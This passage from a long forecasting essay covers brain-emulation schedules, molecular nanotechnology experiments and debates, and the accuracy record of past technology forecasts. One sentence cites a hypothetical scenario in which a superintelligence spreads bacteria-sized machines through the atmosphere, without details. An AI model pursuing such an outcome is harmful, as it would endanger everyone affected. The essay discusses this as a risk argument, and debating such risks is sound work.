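Other projects use similar language for something quite different. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people over five years. These scans measure the combined activity of large groups of neurons. The resulting "digital twin" could be useful for research, but it would be a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense, so completing it would not be evidence that uploading was near.

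### Binder's schedule if AGI arrived now

In 2026 Binder estimated the time for an emulation if AGI arrived immediately. His schedule has three stages.

| Stage | Time | What AI could do | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the rules | 3–12 months | Choose and analyse experiments, replace some with simulations | Growing each batch of neurons, 1–3 months |
| Validate on mice | 2–4 months | Trace the wiring, find errors in the model | Scanning a brain, and scanning again after a failure |
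| Scan a human | 2–4 months | Trace and proofread the wiring | Preparing, staining and imaging the tissue |

The stages mostly have to happen in this order. A mouse emulation can't run without some of the rules, and it would be reckless to destroy a human brain before the method had worked on a mouse.

Laboratories would learn the rules by growing many neurons, stimulating them in different ways, preserving them at chosen moments and examining their molecules. In Binder's optimistic case, AI works out most of the rules from simulations and one batch of neurons, and a second batch confirms them. The mouse emulation then works on the first attempt, and about $10 billion of equipment makes a quick human scan possible. He estimates that this would take roughly six months, although the times he gives for the three stages add up to between seven and 20 months.

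Binder thinks the work could easily take more than a year, because experiments may fail and cautious researchers might want to test monkeys too. He concludes that emulation could come several years after AGI, but probably not several months after. Amodei is more pessimistic and doubts that uploading will fit into his 5-to-10-year window.

Binder is less clear about the AI capabilities he assumes than about the schedule. He asks what would happen if AGI arrived tomorrow, but relies on *superintelligent* AI to remove the non-physical bottlenecks. AI at the level of good human scientists could still proofread the scans, but it would probably choose worse experiments, and each extra batch of neurons would add one to three months.

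Schons and Binder differ by decades mainly because Schons doesn't assume AGI, but his objection about sequential steps still applies to Binder's schedule. Suppose the project has 24 sequential steps, each with a 90% chance of working the first time. The chance that they all do is only 8%, so six months would be very optimistic. On average, though, the project would need fewer than three repeats, which would add about five months if each took two months. The delay would reach decades only if steps failed far more often or took years to repeat.

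### Equipment for a human scan

Binder's preferred method is expansion microscopy. Workers or robots would cut the brain into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre, swell each one to about 16 times its width, stain it and image it. The best system that has traced neurons densely this way would take about 900,000 microscope-years to image a human brain. A faster microscope exists, but its images aren't yet sharp enough. If engineers could combine its speed with the first system's sharpness, the total would fall to 16,000 microscope-years. Electron microscopy would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion.

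The first row of this table gives Binder's figures for a one-year scan, and the other rows scale them in proportion.

| Imaging time | Microscopes | Cost of microscope parts | Workers preparing tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16,000 | $0.8–1.6 billion | 1,000–2,000 |
| 3 months | 64,000 | $3–6 billion | 4,000–8,000 |
| 1 month | 192,000 | $10–19 billion | 12,000–24,000 |

More machines can't shorten the chemical preparation, which Binder thinks would take at least several weeks. His breakdown of the work, drafted largely by Anthropic's Claude, allows 6.5 hours to image each block, but the existing system took that long to image a thousandth of a block. With 16,000 microscopes, each block would take almost five days, which fits the one-year total but slightly lengthens the shortest possible scan.

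Building the microscopes could cause a longer delay. Manufacturers now make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year, and a three-month scan would need 64,000. Binder considers assembly easy and the supply of cameras, lasers and precision parts the main constraint. He expects factories to build the microscopes while other laboratories learn the rules, so he adds no time to the schedule. That may be right if industry is already highly automated. If AGI arrived tomorrow, however, a new factory could take a year to build, longer than his whole optimistic schedule. The human scan would then have to wait for microscopes or run more slowly with fewer.

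### What the scan might miss

An electron microscope shows the shape of a synapse but little about its molecules, which affect how strongly it responds. Expansion microscopy can label four to six kinds of protein at a time, and about 20 with repeated staining. If a good model needed 200 proteins, as Schons worries it might, laboratories would have to stain and image the tissue about 40 times. If every round needed full-resolution images, the scan would take 640,000 microscope-years instead of 16,000.

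Researchers don't yet know which molecules a brain model needs to include. They could find out by leaving different ones out of models of flies, fish and mice, and AI could run many of these comparisons at once. But if they discovered only after scanning a person that the scan had missed a necessary molecule, they couldn't scan again, because the first scan would have destroyed the brain. This is a strong reason to spend longer on animals than Binder's fastest schedule allows.

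Binder doubts that a superintelligence could invent a fundamentally better scanner, because the information is spread through 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue in details about 15 nanometres wide. Methods that work on a living brain are far too coarse or can't image deep enough.

Known methods support his view. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an X-ray project that aims to image 0.2 cubic millimetres a second, which would cover a human brain in about 70 days. But its images would be about 20 times too coarse to show the necessary detail. Swelling the tissue to 20 times its width would fix this but increase its volume 8,000-fold, so the scan would take about 1,500 years.

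Binder's argument is weaker against methods that nobody has invented yet. He estimates that a brain contains about two petabytes of useful information, and that the images would be roughly 500,000 times as large. A method that measured only the useful part could in theory be much faster. Some researchers already label neurons with DNA barcodes and read the connections by sequencing, though this requires infecting a living brain with viruses and has not mapped a whole brain densely. Binder mentions nanobots as another possibility and says he hasn't tried hard to think of alternatives.

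Even a scanner that imaged a human brain instantly would cut only two to four months from the schedule, plus part of the time allotted to mice. Learning the rules could still take up to a year.

### Long-term learning and personal identity

The rules for slow changes are the least certain part of Binder's schedule. He notes that nobody has worked out the full rules for even one type of neuron, and the human brain has hundreds of types. If researchers can study each type separately, a million measurements might be enough, costing about $100 million. If the rules depend heavily on context, they might need 100 million or more, costing $5 billion to $10 billion.

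With enough equipment, laboratories could make most of these measurements at the same time, so the greater risk to the schedule is measuring the wrong thing. Each measurement destroys the neuron, so it shows only one moment, and neurons in a dish may not behave like those in an adult brain. Simulating every molecule would avoid both problems, but with current methods it costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement. Binder thinks superintelligent AI could greatly reduce that cost, though he still expects that at least one batch of real neurons will be needed as a check.

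Small errors in the rules could have large effects. Antidepressants, lost sleep and minor genetic differences can all change how people learn or feel. Binder therefore worries that an emulation with slightly wrong rules might be recognisable as the original person but behave as if drunk or insane.

Testing an emulation would be slow. Binder estimates that it could run at up to five times normal speed, so observing a year of its life would take at least ten weeks. If the test revealed a fault, researchers would have to correct the rules and start again. The two to four months he allows for mice would be enough to test movement and simple memory, but would allow hardly any testing of how a mouse develops over most of a year.

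Researchers also could not compare the copy with the original, because the scan destroys the original. They could instead teach a mouse a route through a maze, scan its brain, and see whether the emulation knew the way. For a person, they could ask about private memories recorded beforehand. These tests would work only if the scan had captured the memories, and whether it can is still an open question. A panel that included Januszewski discussed a related question in The Transmitter's *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections*. In one survey, neuroscientists gave a median probability of about 40% that any long-term memories could be extracted from a static picture of the brain's structure.

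Schons's date for a human model doesn't depend on any of this. He expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would not preserve anyone's personality. A forecast of a generic human emulation by the late 2040s could therefore be right even if nobody had uploaded a particular person.

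## Disputed designs and laboratory results: molecular nanotechnology

Experts on molecular nanotechnology disagree about whether anyone could ever build its most ambitious form, a general-purpose molecular factory. A forecaster therefore can't add up an agreed list of steps the way Binder did for uploading, where researchers mostly agree on the steps and argue about how long each would take.

### Drexler's molecular factory

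Eric Drexler worked out the idea in most detail in *Nanosystems* (1992), a book of exploratory engineering based on his doctoral thesis at MIT. In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid or gas collide at random until they react. In Drexler's factory, tiny machines would hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot on the product, where it would form a bond, a process called mechanosynthesis. Other machines would join the resulting parts into larger ones until the product was big enough to pick up.

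Small machines can work fast because their parts travel short distances. If an arm one metre long makes one movement a second, an arm 100 nanometres long whose tip moves at the same speed makes ten million a second. Drexler calculated that a factory weighing about a kilogram could make roughly a kilogram of products an hour. If those products included everything needed for another factory, the number of factories could double within hours, compared with about two weeks for Binder's solar grid.

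Drexler chose diamond and similarly stiff materials for most of the parts. Heat makes molecules vibrate, so an arm that bent too easily would often miss its target.

Researchers have followed two routes towards such a factory. The direct route uses a scanning probe microscope, which senses a surface with a very sharp needle and can push or pull single atoms. The other route starts from biology. Drexler proposed it in 1981, as he recalls in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* (2024). Engineers would design proteins that hold reactive molecules in position, use them to make machines from stiffer materials, and then use those machines to make better ones. Folded DNA could also supply the first parts.

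### The Smalley debate and the 2006 review

In 2001 the chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that such machines could not work. He thought that to control a reaction, a machine would have to hold all the atoms around the reaction site as well as the one it was adding. Its "fingers" would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that had bonded to a finger might not come off.

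Drexler replied, in an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003, that he had never proposed such fingers. He said his machines would hold one reactive molecule and bring it to the right place, and that enzymes and ribosomes already guide reactions without gripping every atom. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he pointed out that enzymes work in water and that living things don't make steel or silicon crystals. He expected that pushing two molecules together without an enzyme's help would seldom give the intended reaction. Drexler answered that his factory would need neither water nor enzymes, because controlling the molecules' positions would itself prevent most unwanted reactions.

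Neither man had the experiments to settle this. In *A Matter of Size* (2006), a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed Drexler's analysis and did not find the factory impossible. It concluded that calculations could not yet reliably predict which reactions such a factory could perform, how often it would make mistakes, how fast it would run or how efficiently it would use energy. It also concluded that nobody could predict the best research path. The committee recommended funding experiments that could test the theory, and Drexler calls these recommendations favourable. But the committee's doubts matter more to a forecaster, because the work needed depends heavily on the quantities it thought nobody could yet predict.

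### The failed attempt on diamond

In the early 2000s, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led the Nanofactory Collaboration, an attempt to build a molecular factory by the direct route. The collaboration planned to place atoms on diamond, then assemble complex structures, run many tools in parallel, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, gives a history of the project in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023).

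In one of its papers, the team simulated a tool that carried two carbon atoms on a small cage containing germanium. Putting the pair down was easy, because bonding to the diamond released about 3 electronvolts (breaking a strong carbon bond takes about 5). It was harder to pull the tool away without the pair, which could reach a lower energy by leaving with the tool. In four out of five simulations the pair did not stay on the diamond, although a later paper reported that a better simulation worked every time. The tools would also have stuck to one another if they touched, so the problem Smalley called "sticky fingers" was real even though this design had no fingers.

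Philip Moriarty's group at Nottingham, the only experimental team in the project, never got far enough to test the tool. It spent ten months on diamond and obtained a few poor images. Researchers working on silicon can repair a damaged needle by pressing it gently into the surface, but on diamond the group had to move the needle to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. The group changed to silicon and flipped a mechanical switch made of atoms, but it didn't deposit any atoms.

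This is good evidence that simulations of a reaction can miss the practical step that delays a project. In 2023 titotal guessed that a Drexler-style factory was at least 60 years away at the existing rate of research, if it was possible at all. Moriarty told titotal that nobody had yet assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a probe.

### Carbon atoms on silicon

Freitas and Merkle now belong to a large team at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company that has since gone well beyond those results. Its method addresses the old problem that researchers seldom know exactly how the atoms at the end of a needle are arranged. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, replaced the needle with a flat-topped silicon chip and scattered tall molecules on the surface below it. Each upright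 molecule acts as a needle of known structure and can also react with the chip, so it serves as both a sensor and a tool.

The team first used these tools to remove single hydrogen atoms. It lined up a tool with one chosen atom, switched off the voltage, brought the two together and pulled them apart. The tool removed the hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials.

In May 2026 the same company reported placing carbon. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) describe the work in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. They began with a silicon surface covered in hydrogen, which stops it from reacting. They removed two hydrogen atoms to expose a place for carbon to bond, then brought up a tool carrying two carbon atoms. They moved it closer in steps of 50 picometres, less than half the length of the carbon pair, and took an image after each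 step until something changed. They did this nine times to form an X of 18 carbon atoms.

They also added a second pair of atoms to a pair already on the surface, making a chain of four. The table shows how often each step worked as they built two such chains side by side.

| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place the first pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
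| Extend one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

At these rates, all four steps would succeed in a row about 70% of the time.

Preparing the surface made a large difference. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), Blue, Morin and colleagues used the same kind of tool on bare silicon and placed carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the other attempts, the tool pulled out a silicon atom instead. The team could rarely plan more than about five steps ahead.

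They then redesigned the tool to remove silicon on purpose. They replaced its germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened its legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, and the team used it to cut an L-shape by removing about ten atoms. That record is still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2%.

Together these results answer Smalley's objection for a few reactions by showing that mechanical motion can make an intended bond and that the tool can detach. But the experiments took place in ultra-high vacuum at 4 kelvin, or 77 kelvin in some of the silicon work, and involved only hydrogen, carbon and silicon.

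### Automation and biological machines

Other groups have made atomic construction less laborious. In *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025), Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States trained an AI to slide carbon monoxide molecules across copper. One model found the molecules in an image. A second chose the voltage, the current and the speed of the needle, and received a higher reward the closer a molecule came to its target.

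The AI arranged 37 molecules in a pattern that makes the electrons in the copper behave like those in graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. According to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), this took about 900 moves over 25 hours. People still had to step in when the needle changed shape, and Narasimha and colleagues retrained the model when they fitted a new needle. The molecules only slid along the surface and formed no bonds with one another, so the AI's task was much easier than mechanosynthesis.

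Chemists and bioengineers taking the biological route have built moving parts but no factory. titotal describes a British team's molecular arm, driven by changes in acidity, that picks up a cargo molecule on one side, swings across and releases it on the other. Another team used a robot made of folded DNA to attack tumours in mice. In 2022 researchers in Munich built a rotary motor from folded DNA and used an alternating electric field to drive it in one direction. Some of the latest AI-designed proteins can bind to chosen targets, but most candidates still fail in the laboratory.

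### How far away a factory is

A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. One tool placing a pair of atoms every minute would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ years to assemble it, which is a few billion times the age of the universe. Assembling it in an hour would take about 7 × 10¹⁵ tools, each placing a million pairs a second.

The number of tools is less of an obstacle than it looks. If one tool could help make another, 53 doublings would produce seven million billion tools. The difficult part is building the first system that can copy itself, and present experiments lack most of what such a system would need.

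Reliability is one shortfall. If a machine part took 10,000 placements and a single mistake ruined it, a factory could fail only about once in 100,000 placements to get 90% of the parts right. Placing the first carbon pair now fails about 7% of the time, roughly 6,000 times the allowable rate. Correcting mistakes would relax the requirement, and Blue and colleagues have already used a tool to remove a stray silicon atom. But finding each mistake currently requires taking another image.

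Chemists make the tools by ordinary synthesis, and each tool delivers a single pair of carbon atoms, so a factory would have to make its own tools or reload them. It would also need a supply of raw material, a source of power and moving parts. Nobody has built any of these with a probe. The laboratory work has shown that the basic operation is possible, but it isn't yet a useful basis for estimating how much work remains.

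### Can design and simulation replace experiments?

Drexler thinks AI has removed the main obstacle on the biological route. Protein design was "remarkably difficult" for 40 years, until deep learning made it practical. He accepts that the chain of further developments "remains long", with several more generations of materials and devices after proteins. But he expects that "Design will again be the bottleneck, and AI will again set the pace." On this view, most of the difficulty is in the W term of T = S + W/E, which abundant AI could get through quickly.

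Some people who worry about AI go much further and imagine a superintelligence that designs working nanotechnology with hardly any experiments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of AI, described a scenario of this kind in which machines the size of bacteria spread through the atmosphere, and titotal wrote the post about nanobots in response.

The case against is based on how much computation accurate simulation requires. The equations of quantum mechanics govern every chemical reaction, but nobody can solve them exactly for more than a few particles, so chemists use approximations. A common one, density functional theory, takes about eight times as long when the number of electrons doubles, and some more accurate methods take 128 times as long. titotal notes that good simulations can already take days or weeks on a supercomputer.

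The head of a molecular nanotechnology company made a stronger version of this argument in an online debate. Simulations that needed little computing power had given precise predictions about reactions on diamond, but those predictions failed in the laboratory. AI learned to predict protein shapes from hundreds of thousands of structures already measured, but no such collection exists for mechanosynthesis. An AI trained only on unreliable simulations could not tell which ones were wrong. The executive concluded that development would take years of laboratory work, whether people or AI did the thinking.

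Another participant replied with a thought experiment in which 10,000 of the smartest human scientists and engineers, immortal and with perfect memories, can think for a billion years. They may use 10³⁰ computer operations but can run almost no experiments. The participant guessed they would have about a 40% chance of working out how to build the technology. The executive was sure they would fail, and compared them to people trying to deduce how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back.

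That comparison is too pessimistic, because the known laws of physics determine how two molecules react, whereas the scientists can't work out the number of fingers from any such law. The full calculation of a reaction is too large for them to carry out, so they would need a simpler one that is accurate enough, and a way to recognise it without experiments. A billion years of thought might well produce better approximations, but it would be hard to know which to trust.

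The CBN experiments provide a small test. When Cowie and colleagues pull a tool away, either the bond holding the carbon to the tool or the one holding it to the surface has to break. They calculated nearly equal strengths for the two bonds, 5.200 electronvolts for the tool's and 5.139 for the surface's, but in practice the tool's bond was almost always the one that broke. Blue and colleagues calculated that replacing germanium with carbon would strengthen the tool's bond to about 5.5 electronvolts, and they expected the new tool to keep its carbon, which it did every time.

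So calculation was a good guide only when the difference was large. An AI could choose reactions with wide margins, which is how exploratory engineers usually work. It would then need fewer experiments but have fewer reactions to choose from.

The two sides disagree mainly about the chemistry needed to make the machine parts, and less about the design of the machines. Drexler writes that existing software can easily model the necessary machinery. The executive agreed that AI could greatly speed up the design of rigid, slow-moving parts, because fast, simple methods are accurate enough for them.

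### How slow the experiments would be

Even if simulations are unreliable, experiments need not take long. At the pace of the Oak Ridge system, one microscope would make 100,000 moves in about four months, and 100 microscopes would take little more than a day. Mechanosynthesis is harder to automate, but more equipment can fix a shortage of data.

Developing new tools is slower. If a tool fails, chemists have to design another, synthesise it, put it on a surface and check that it stands upright before they can try it. These rounds are part of S, and more microscopes wouldn't shorten them.

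This was also the main point of disagreement when Daniel Kokotajlo, who had forecast very early dates for a Dyson swarm, commented on titotal's post. He thought ordinary human research would probably not produce molecular factories within our lifetimes, but he asked what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. titotal guessed that they would still fail, because human laboratory staff would work at human speed and a specialised automated laboratory would probably take more than a few years to build. Kokotajlo thought that superintelligences with a country's cooperation could build such a laboratory in a year or two, and could direct human workers in the meantime.

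Kokotajlo and titotal agreed more than this suggests. Both gave at least a 95% chance that some self-replicating machine more impressive than a bacterium is physically possible. For diamond, titotal's figure was at most 10% and Kokotajlo's was about 80%. But Kokotajlo gave only about a 5% chance that superintelligences would use diamond, because he thought some easier material would probably be good enough.

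Another commenter, Muireall, pointed out that machines made from the easier material would lack very stiff parts and so end up much more like living cells. Their parts would drift into place, each step would succeed only some of the time, and they would need other machines to repair and recycle them. A factory of such machines might arrive sooner but do much less than the one in *Nanosystems*.

### Snodin's definitions and probabilities

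A forecast has to define its target because the target can change so much. In 2022 Ben Snodin, who studied nanotechnology strategy at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, distinguished several versions of the technology and guessed the probability that each is possible. APM stands for atomically precise manufacturing.

| Snodin's term | Meaning | Chance that it is possible |
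|---|---|---|
| Core APM | Nanoscale machines that assemble small molecules into useful, exact products | Certain, since ribosomes do it |
| Complex APM | A complicated system of stiff machines that works fast in a vacuum and feeds larger assembly machines | 50% |
| Consequential APM | Complex APM that makes a wide range of excellent products for at most $1,000 a kilogram, and its own weight of them within three days | 5–25% |
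| Advanced nanotechnology | Any technology based on nanoscale machinery with roughly that manufacturing ability or better | 20–70% |

The last figure is higher than the one above it because it includes designs that rely less on stiff parts. "Possible" here means that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could build the technology, with no limit on time.

Snodin then estimated the chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040. Without transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, it was 1–2%. For the case where such AI comes first, he multiplied three guesses:

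16% × 50% × 40% ≈ 3%

The 16% is the chance of transformative AI by 2040, and the 50% is the chance that the technology is possible. The 40% is the chance that AI would then develop it before 2040. This gave a total of 4–5%. Assuming the technology is possible, his median date was about 2110. He described all these numbers as rough and unstable.

The low total comes mostly from doubt about AI. Someone certain that transformative AI would arrive by 2040, who kept Snodin's other two guesses, would get 20%. If they expected the AI well before 2040, they should also raise the 40%, because the AI would have more time.

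The laboratory results since 2022 are also a reason to raise Snodin's figures a little. He thought that probe microscopes were probably not the best route, but that unexpectedly fast progress with them was perhaps the most likely way for the technology to prove easier than it seemed. The CBN team has made progress of that kind, although it is still very far from complex APM. In a comment on titotal's post, Snodin said he expected molecular nanotechnology to come relatively late among the technologies that AI might develop, but perhaps still soon in absolute terms.

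### Forecasting when the difficulty is unknown

Kokotajlo sensibly suggested handling this much uncertainty by estimating the work needed as a probability distribution over several orders of magnitude, rather than as one figure. A forecaster can then see how much of that range the assumed AI could cover.

Suppose that a molecular factory needs between 10,000 and 10 billion expert-years of research, and that each of the six factors of ten in this range is equally likely to contain the true figure. A million effective experts working for five years would supply 5 million expert-years. That covers 2.7 of the six factors of ten, which gives a 45% chance of doing enough research. Ten times as many experts would raise the chance only to 62%.

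The same method works for experiments that must happen in sequence. Suppose the factory needs between 10 and 100,000 rounds of experiments, again with each factor of ten equally likely. The table shows the chance of finishing them in time.

| Time available | One round a month | One round a week | One round a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10% | 25% | 47% |
| 5 years | 19% | 35% | 57% |
| 10 years | 27% | 43% | 64% |
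| 50 years | 44% | 60% | 82% |

With one round a week, the median time is 19 years, but the middle 80% of the range runs from about six months to 760 years, so the median alone would be a misleading forecast. The argument about automated laboratories matters a good deal because going from monthly to daily rounds triples the chance of success within five years.

The project has to finish both the research and the experiments. With weekly rounds, its chance of doing so within five years is about 16% if the two difficulties are unrelated, and 35% if whatever makes one easy also makes the other easy. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance that the factory is possible should halve these figures, to about 8% and 18%.

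These percentages depend on the ranges, which are invented for the example. Someone with a good reason to rule out needing more than 1,000 rounds would get much earlier dates. The ranges should also change as evidence comes in. If two years of weekly rounds produced no factory, that would rule out the lowest numbers of rounds, and the chance of success in the next five years would be about 18%, compared with 35% for the first five. The 18% figure assumes the factory is possible, and two years of failure would be some evidence that it isn't.

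## The record of past forecasts and the judgement of experts

The last example used invented ranges, but a real forecaster has to choose defensible ones. Estimates of expert-years, rounds of experiments and doubling times depend partly on judgement, so it matters how well people have judged future technologies before.

Denain and Ho cite two successes in their essay for Epoch AI. Tsiolkovsky correctly identified suitable rocket fuels using his rocket equation, but the equation gave no date for the first flight. In 1945, Arthur C. Clarke proposed that three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay radio, television and telephone signals to nearly the whole world. He worked out the orbits and the number of satellites from known physics, but he could not have used it to predict that engineers would take about 19 years to catch up.

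Clarke also made forecasts with dates, and some of them failed badly, as Karnofsky shows in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. In 1949 Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. In 1960 he imagined that huge factories might be extracting metals from seawater before the end of the century, using cheap power from fusion reactors, but no fusion power plant had been built when the century ended.

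The physicist Gerard O'Neill made similar mistakes about space colonies. In 1981 he predicted that many would exist by about 2010, with more under construction every year. He thought a fleet of reusable spacecraft from the 1990s could carry several hundred million people a year into space and back. None of this would violate a known law of physics. According to the software engineer Dan Luu, O'Neill had noticed that earlier futurists underestimated spaceflight, and he tried to do the opposite. Luu found no checkable prediction of O'Neill's that had come true.

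Such examples prove little in either direction. Denain and Ho admit that they selected theirs, and a sceptic could just as conveniently choose O'Neill. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, noted that most arguments on this subject rely on anecdotes chosen to suit the conclusion. People also remember the designs that worked, so nobody knows how many sound proposals from Tsiolkovsky's time were never realised. A fairer test is to choose forecasters without looking at their results and then score all their predictions.

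### Scoring the futurists

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), tried to arrange a test of this kind. He chose Clarke, Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein because they are known as the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. A research firm, Arb, collected about a third of their nonfiction, extracted the predictions and hired contractors to help score them. Arb left out their stories, which were what the three were famous for.

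The table counts predictions made at least 30 years ahead that the scorers could call right or wrong. "Difficult" predictions went beyond the trends of the time or were unusually detailed.

| Writer | Correct, all predictions | Correct, technological capabilities only | Correct, difficult and dated predictions about capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 5 of 6 |
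| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 6 of 11 |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 0 of 1 |

Karnofsky thinks this record looks "fine", especially for writers who were mostly making casual guesses, and he expects more careful forecasts to do better. But the percentages leave out ambiguous cases and near misses. If those counted as failures, Asimov's score on technological capabilities would fall from 73% to 48%. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb assigned them the average horizon of the same writer's dated ones. The last column, the most relevant to a forecast such as "molecular nanotechnology by 2040", has only 18 predictions, 11 of them correct.

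Luu reached a much harsher verdict by scoring people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% of his predictions right in the part of his book that Luu checked, the inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7%, and the business writer Patrick Dixon did best with 10%. Luu found better records among people who knew one field deeply, such as the programmer Steve Yegge and the leaders of Microsoft in the 1990s. But Luu picked these people from memory and acknowledges that this could bias the comparison.

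Kurzweil's measured accuracy depends heavily on how his predictions are scored. He has claimed to be 86% accurate. Luu scored a list of predictions that an article had cited to support that figure, and found 7% accuracy. Karnofsky cites a separate assessment of the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999, which found about as many true as false for 2009, but almost three false for every true one for 2019. Since the results vary this much for one person, a single percentage for "futurists" means very little.

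Luu's account of why the forecasts failed is more useful than the scores. Weak forecasters applied one or two big ideas to everything, knew the subjects only superficially and rarely studied their own mistakes. Many also extended exponential trends too confidently. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years the annual rise would exceed a year. The actual rate was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from removing causes of unusually early death, which can't continue indefinitely.

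Forecasts of self-copying factories could be wrong in the same way. Davidson and Hadshar's figure of 18 doublings in just under six years assumes that the doubling time keeps halving. If it halved once and then stayed constant, the 18 doublings would take ten and a half years. Binder's calculation for the solar grid is less vulnerable to this error because he derives the doubling time from the energy and equipment required, although his estimates of those could also be wrong.

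### Predicting whether and predicting when

Researchers have also checked forecasts by governments, companies and military analysts. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 forecasts of military technology in 2020, published between 1991 and 2000. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world as at least a tested, working system. The forecasts scored 76% on average, with partial credit for those that were partly correct.

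The forecasts were better for information technology than for physical equipment. Those for sensors, communications, command systems and cyber warfare averaged 87%, while those for weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 65%. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) had earlier found a similar gap, using a panel's ratings of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had considered very likely in 1967. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communications were right. Albright suggested that computing was easier to predict because it already had steady trends in cost and performance by 1967. Dyson swarms, brain scanners and molecular factories are physical equipment, and most of them have no history of such trends.

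Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found much lower success rates in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. About 38% of the forecasts they checked succeeded when the horizon was ten years or less, but only 14% when it was longer. Much of the difference from Kott and Perconti's 76% probably comes from the definition of success. Kott and Perconti gave full marks to any technology that worked by 2020, even if it had arrived 15 years early. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen close to the predicted date, within 30% of the forecast's horizon, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded only if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

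By that standard, a prediction that molecular nanotechnology will arrive two years after AGI would be correct only if the technology arrived between about 17 and 31 months after AGI. A forecaster could be right that superintelligence would produce it and still miss a window of about 14 months.

Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same 30% rule to 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those based on expert opinion. The 16% figure is weak evidence about experts in general, because nearly all of those forecasts came from one RAND report of 1964. Trends are also hard to use here. Decades of price data for solar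 panels could help date the early growth of a Dyson swarm, but there is no such data for molecular factories.

The two studies had different results for long horizons. In Mullins's sample, forecasts of more than 20 years did no worse than forecasts of ten years (36% and 34% successful). One reason may be that the 30% rule allows a larger error for longer forecasts, three years either way for a ten-year forecast and nine for a 30-year one. But Fye and colleagues used the same rule and still found a steep drop in success at long horizons.

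*Futurism's Track Record*, a post based on a reading of past predictions, gives the impression that futurists judge feasibility well but are often too optimistic about timing. However, studies by Mullins and by Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. These studies may understate the optimism, because a forecast's error in years can be measured only if the event has happened. O'Neill's forecast of space colonies, for example, would not count towards the average error, because the colonies still don't exist.

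Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study, concluded that such reviews are hard to learn from. Forecasters seldom stated how confident they were, which makes their accuracy hard to judge, since being right 50% of the time is excellent for someone who claimed 50% confidence but poor for someone who claimed 95%. The reviews also lack a good measure of how hard each prediction was. Many forecasts were too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast that the year 2000 would have "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" could be true or false depending on what counts as a high IQ for a machine.

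The evidence suggests that engineering analysis can establish that a technology is possible, and that informed people are often right that it will eventually arrive, but they have no comparable record of predicting when. This is a reason to give wide ranges for development time, whether the forecast is slow or fast.

### Delays in large projects

Builders usually underestimate how long a large project will take, even when the technology already works. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies such projects, told CleanTechnica (2024) that his database had grown to more than 16,000 projects. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, 91.5% of these went over budget, over schedule or both. Flyvbjerg says in Thought Economics' *Only 8.5% of projects meet or exceed their time and budget expectations* that only 0.5% met their budget and schedule and delivered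 the promised benefits.

Cost overruns and delays vary widely by type of project. Nuclear power plants cost 120% more than planned on average and take 65% longer, according to Flyvbjerg's book, as quoted in energyskeptic's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*. The Lowy Institute's *Why big projects fail* reports that solar and wind farms are among the easiest projects in his ranking. A separate study of energy projects, described by Boston University, found that solar farms and transmission lines are often finished early or under budget.

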